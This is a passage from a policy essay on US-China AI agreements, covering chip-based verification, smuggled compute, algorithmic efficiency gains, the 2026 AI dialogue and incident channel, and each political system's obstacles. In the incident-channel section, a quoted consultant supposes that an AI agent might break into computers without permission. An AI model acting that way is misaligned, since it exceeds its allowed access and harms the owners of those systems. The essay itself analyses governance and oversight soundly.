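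*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that governments could eventually check whether projects using thousands of advanced chips follow agreed rules, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology. A government that wanted an agreement in 2030 would have to fund that work years earlier.

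Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist, including those smuggled into China. A thousand B200s could exceed the draft treaty's limit in two weeks, and they would make up less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the smuggled computing power. Export controls make counting harder because they encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, for which no foreign company has sales records. Companies can also rent chips abroad, so a count of the chips inside a country would miss some of those its laboratories use.

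Satellites cannot detect improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that took about 20 times as many three years earlier. A fixed limit on training compute would gradually allow more capable models, so the parties would have to keep lowering it or ban research on algorithms. A research ban would be the hardest part of an agreement to enforce, since a few people can work out a new method with a modest number of chips. Verification is therefore much better suited to a slowdown of several years than to a permanent ban.

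### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments have tried only narrow cooperation so far. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say the talks could give Washington a better view of China's advances and weaknesses. China could learn the same about the United States, which gives both governments a reason to limit what they share.

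The two countries' AI talks began in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A summit between Trump and Xi in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

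The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed on the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but China calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry stressed that the United Nations should be central to governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026)), whereas Trump rejects any "globalist regulation". The names may differ mostly because of Trump's taste, but the disagreement about the UN is substantive and would matter as soon as the two countries wanted others to follow their rules.

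In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would be a useful next step, because each side could improve its own tests without revealing its models. Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, also suggests discussing what developers must do before releasing a system.

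Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no written statement that included the agreement. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody has explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

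United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, said the officials' meeting was confirmed for 27 November. Neither government seems to have said publicly whether it took place or what it produced. The leaders discussed AI in November but published no testing standards or rules for the incident channel.

The channel could still do some good. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell each other, and incidents that no company noticed would still go unreported.

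### What each political system makes harder

An American president can make a promise quickly, but it may not last. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but the next president can then abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China removed its presidential term limits that same year, so Xi can plan for longer, but no Chinese court or legislature could hold him to an agreement he no longer liked. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Trump has only two years left in office.

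Even long-standing talks can stop when relations are at their worst. The American and Chinese armed forces hold talks on avoiding accidents at sea under a 1998 agreement, but these stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*). The AI dialogue could be more fragile because it depends on trade negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

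China's government would probably give up more secrecy than the American government by accepting inspections, because outsiders can already learn a good deal about American laboratories from journalists, company filings and former employees. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project would risk prison, so the layers of verification that rely on people would work worse in China, and an agreement would have to rely more on monitoring devices there. Still, both countries let international inspectors into their chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American companies would also object to foreign inspectors, since a laboratory's secrets may be worth more than anything in a chemical plant.

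China's government can control firms more easily, because it can halt a project without a court order or a new law. But local officials who have money in a laboratory may be slow to enforce such an order, and foreigners would find it hard to tell whether the firm had stopped. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off access to a model within hours, but it has no comparable rule for stopping a training run. Congress could pass one, and outsiders could then follow its enforcement in court. Frudd reports that Trump says he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A slowdown strict enough to matter would almost certainly reduce the value of the leading AI companies, at least at first.
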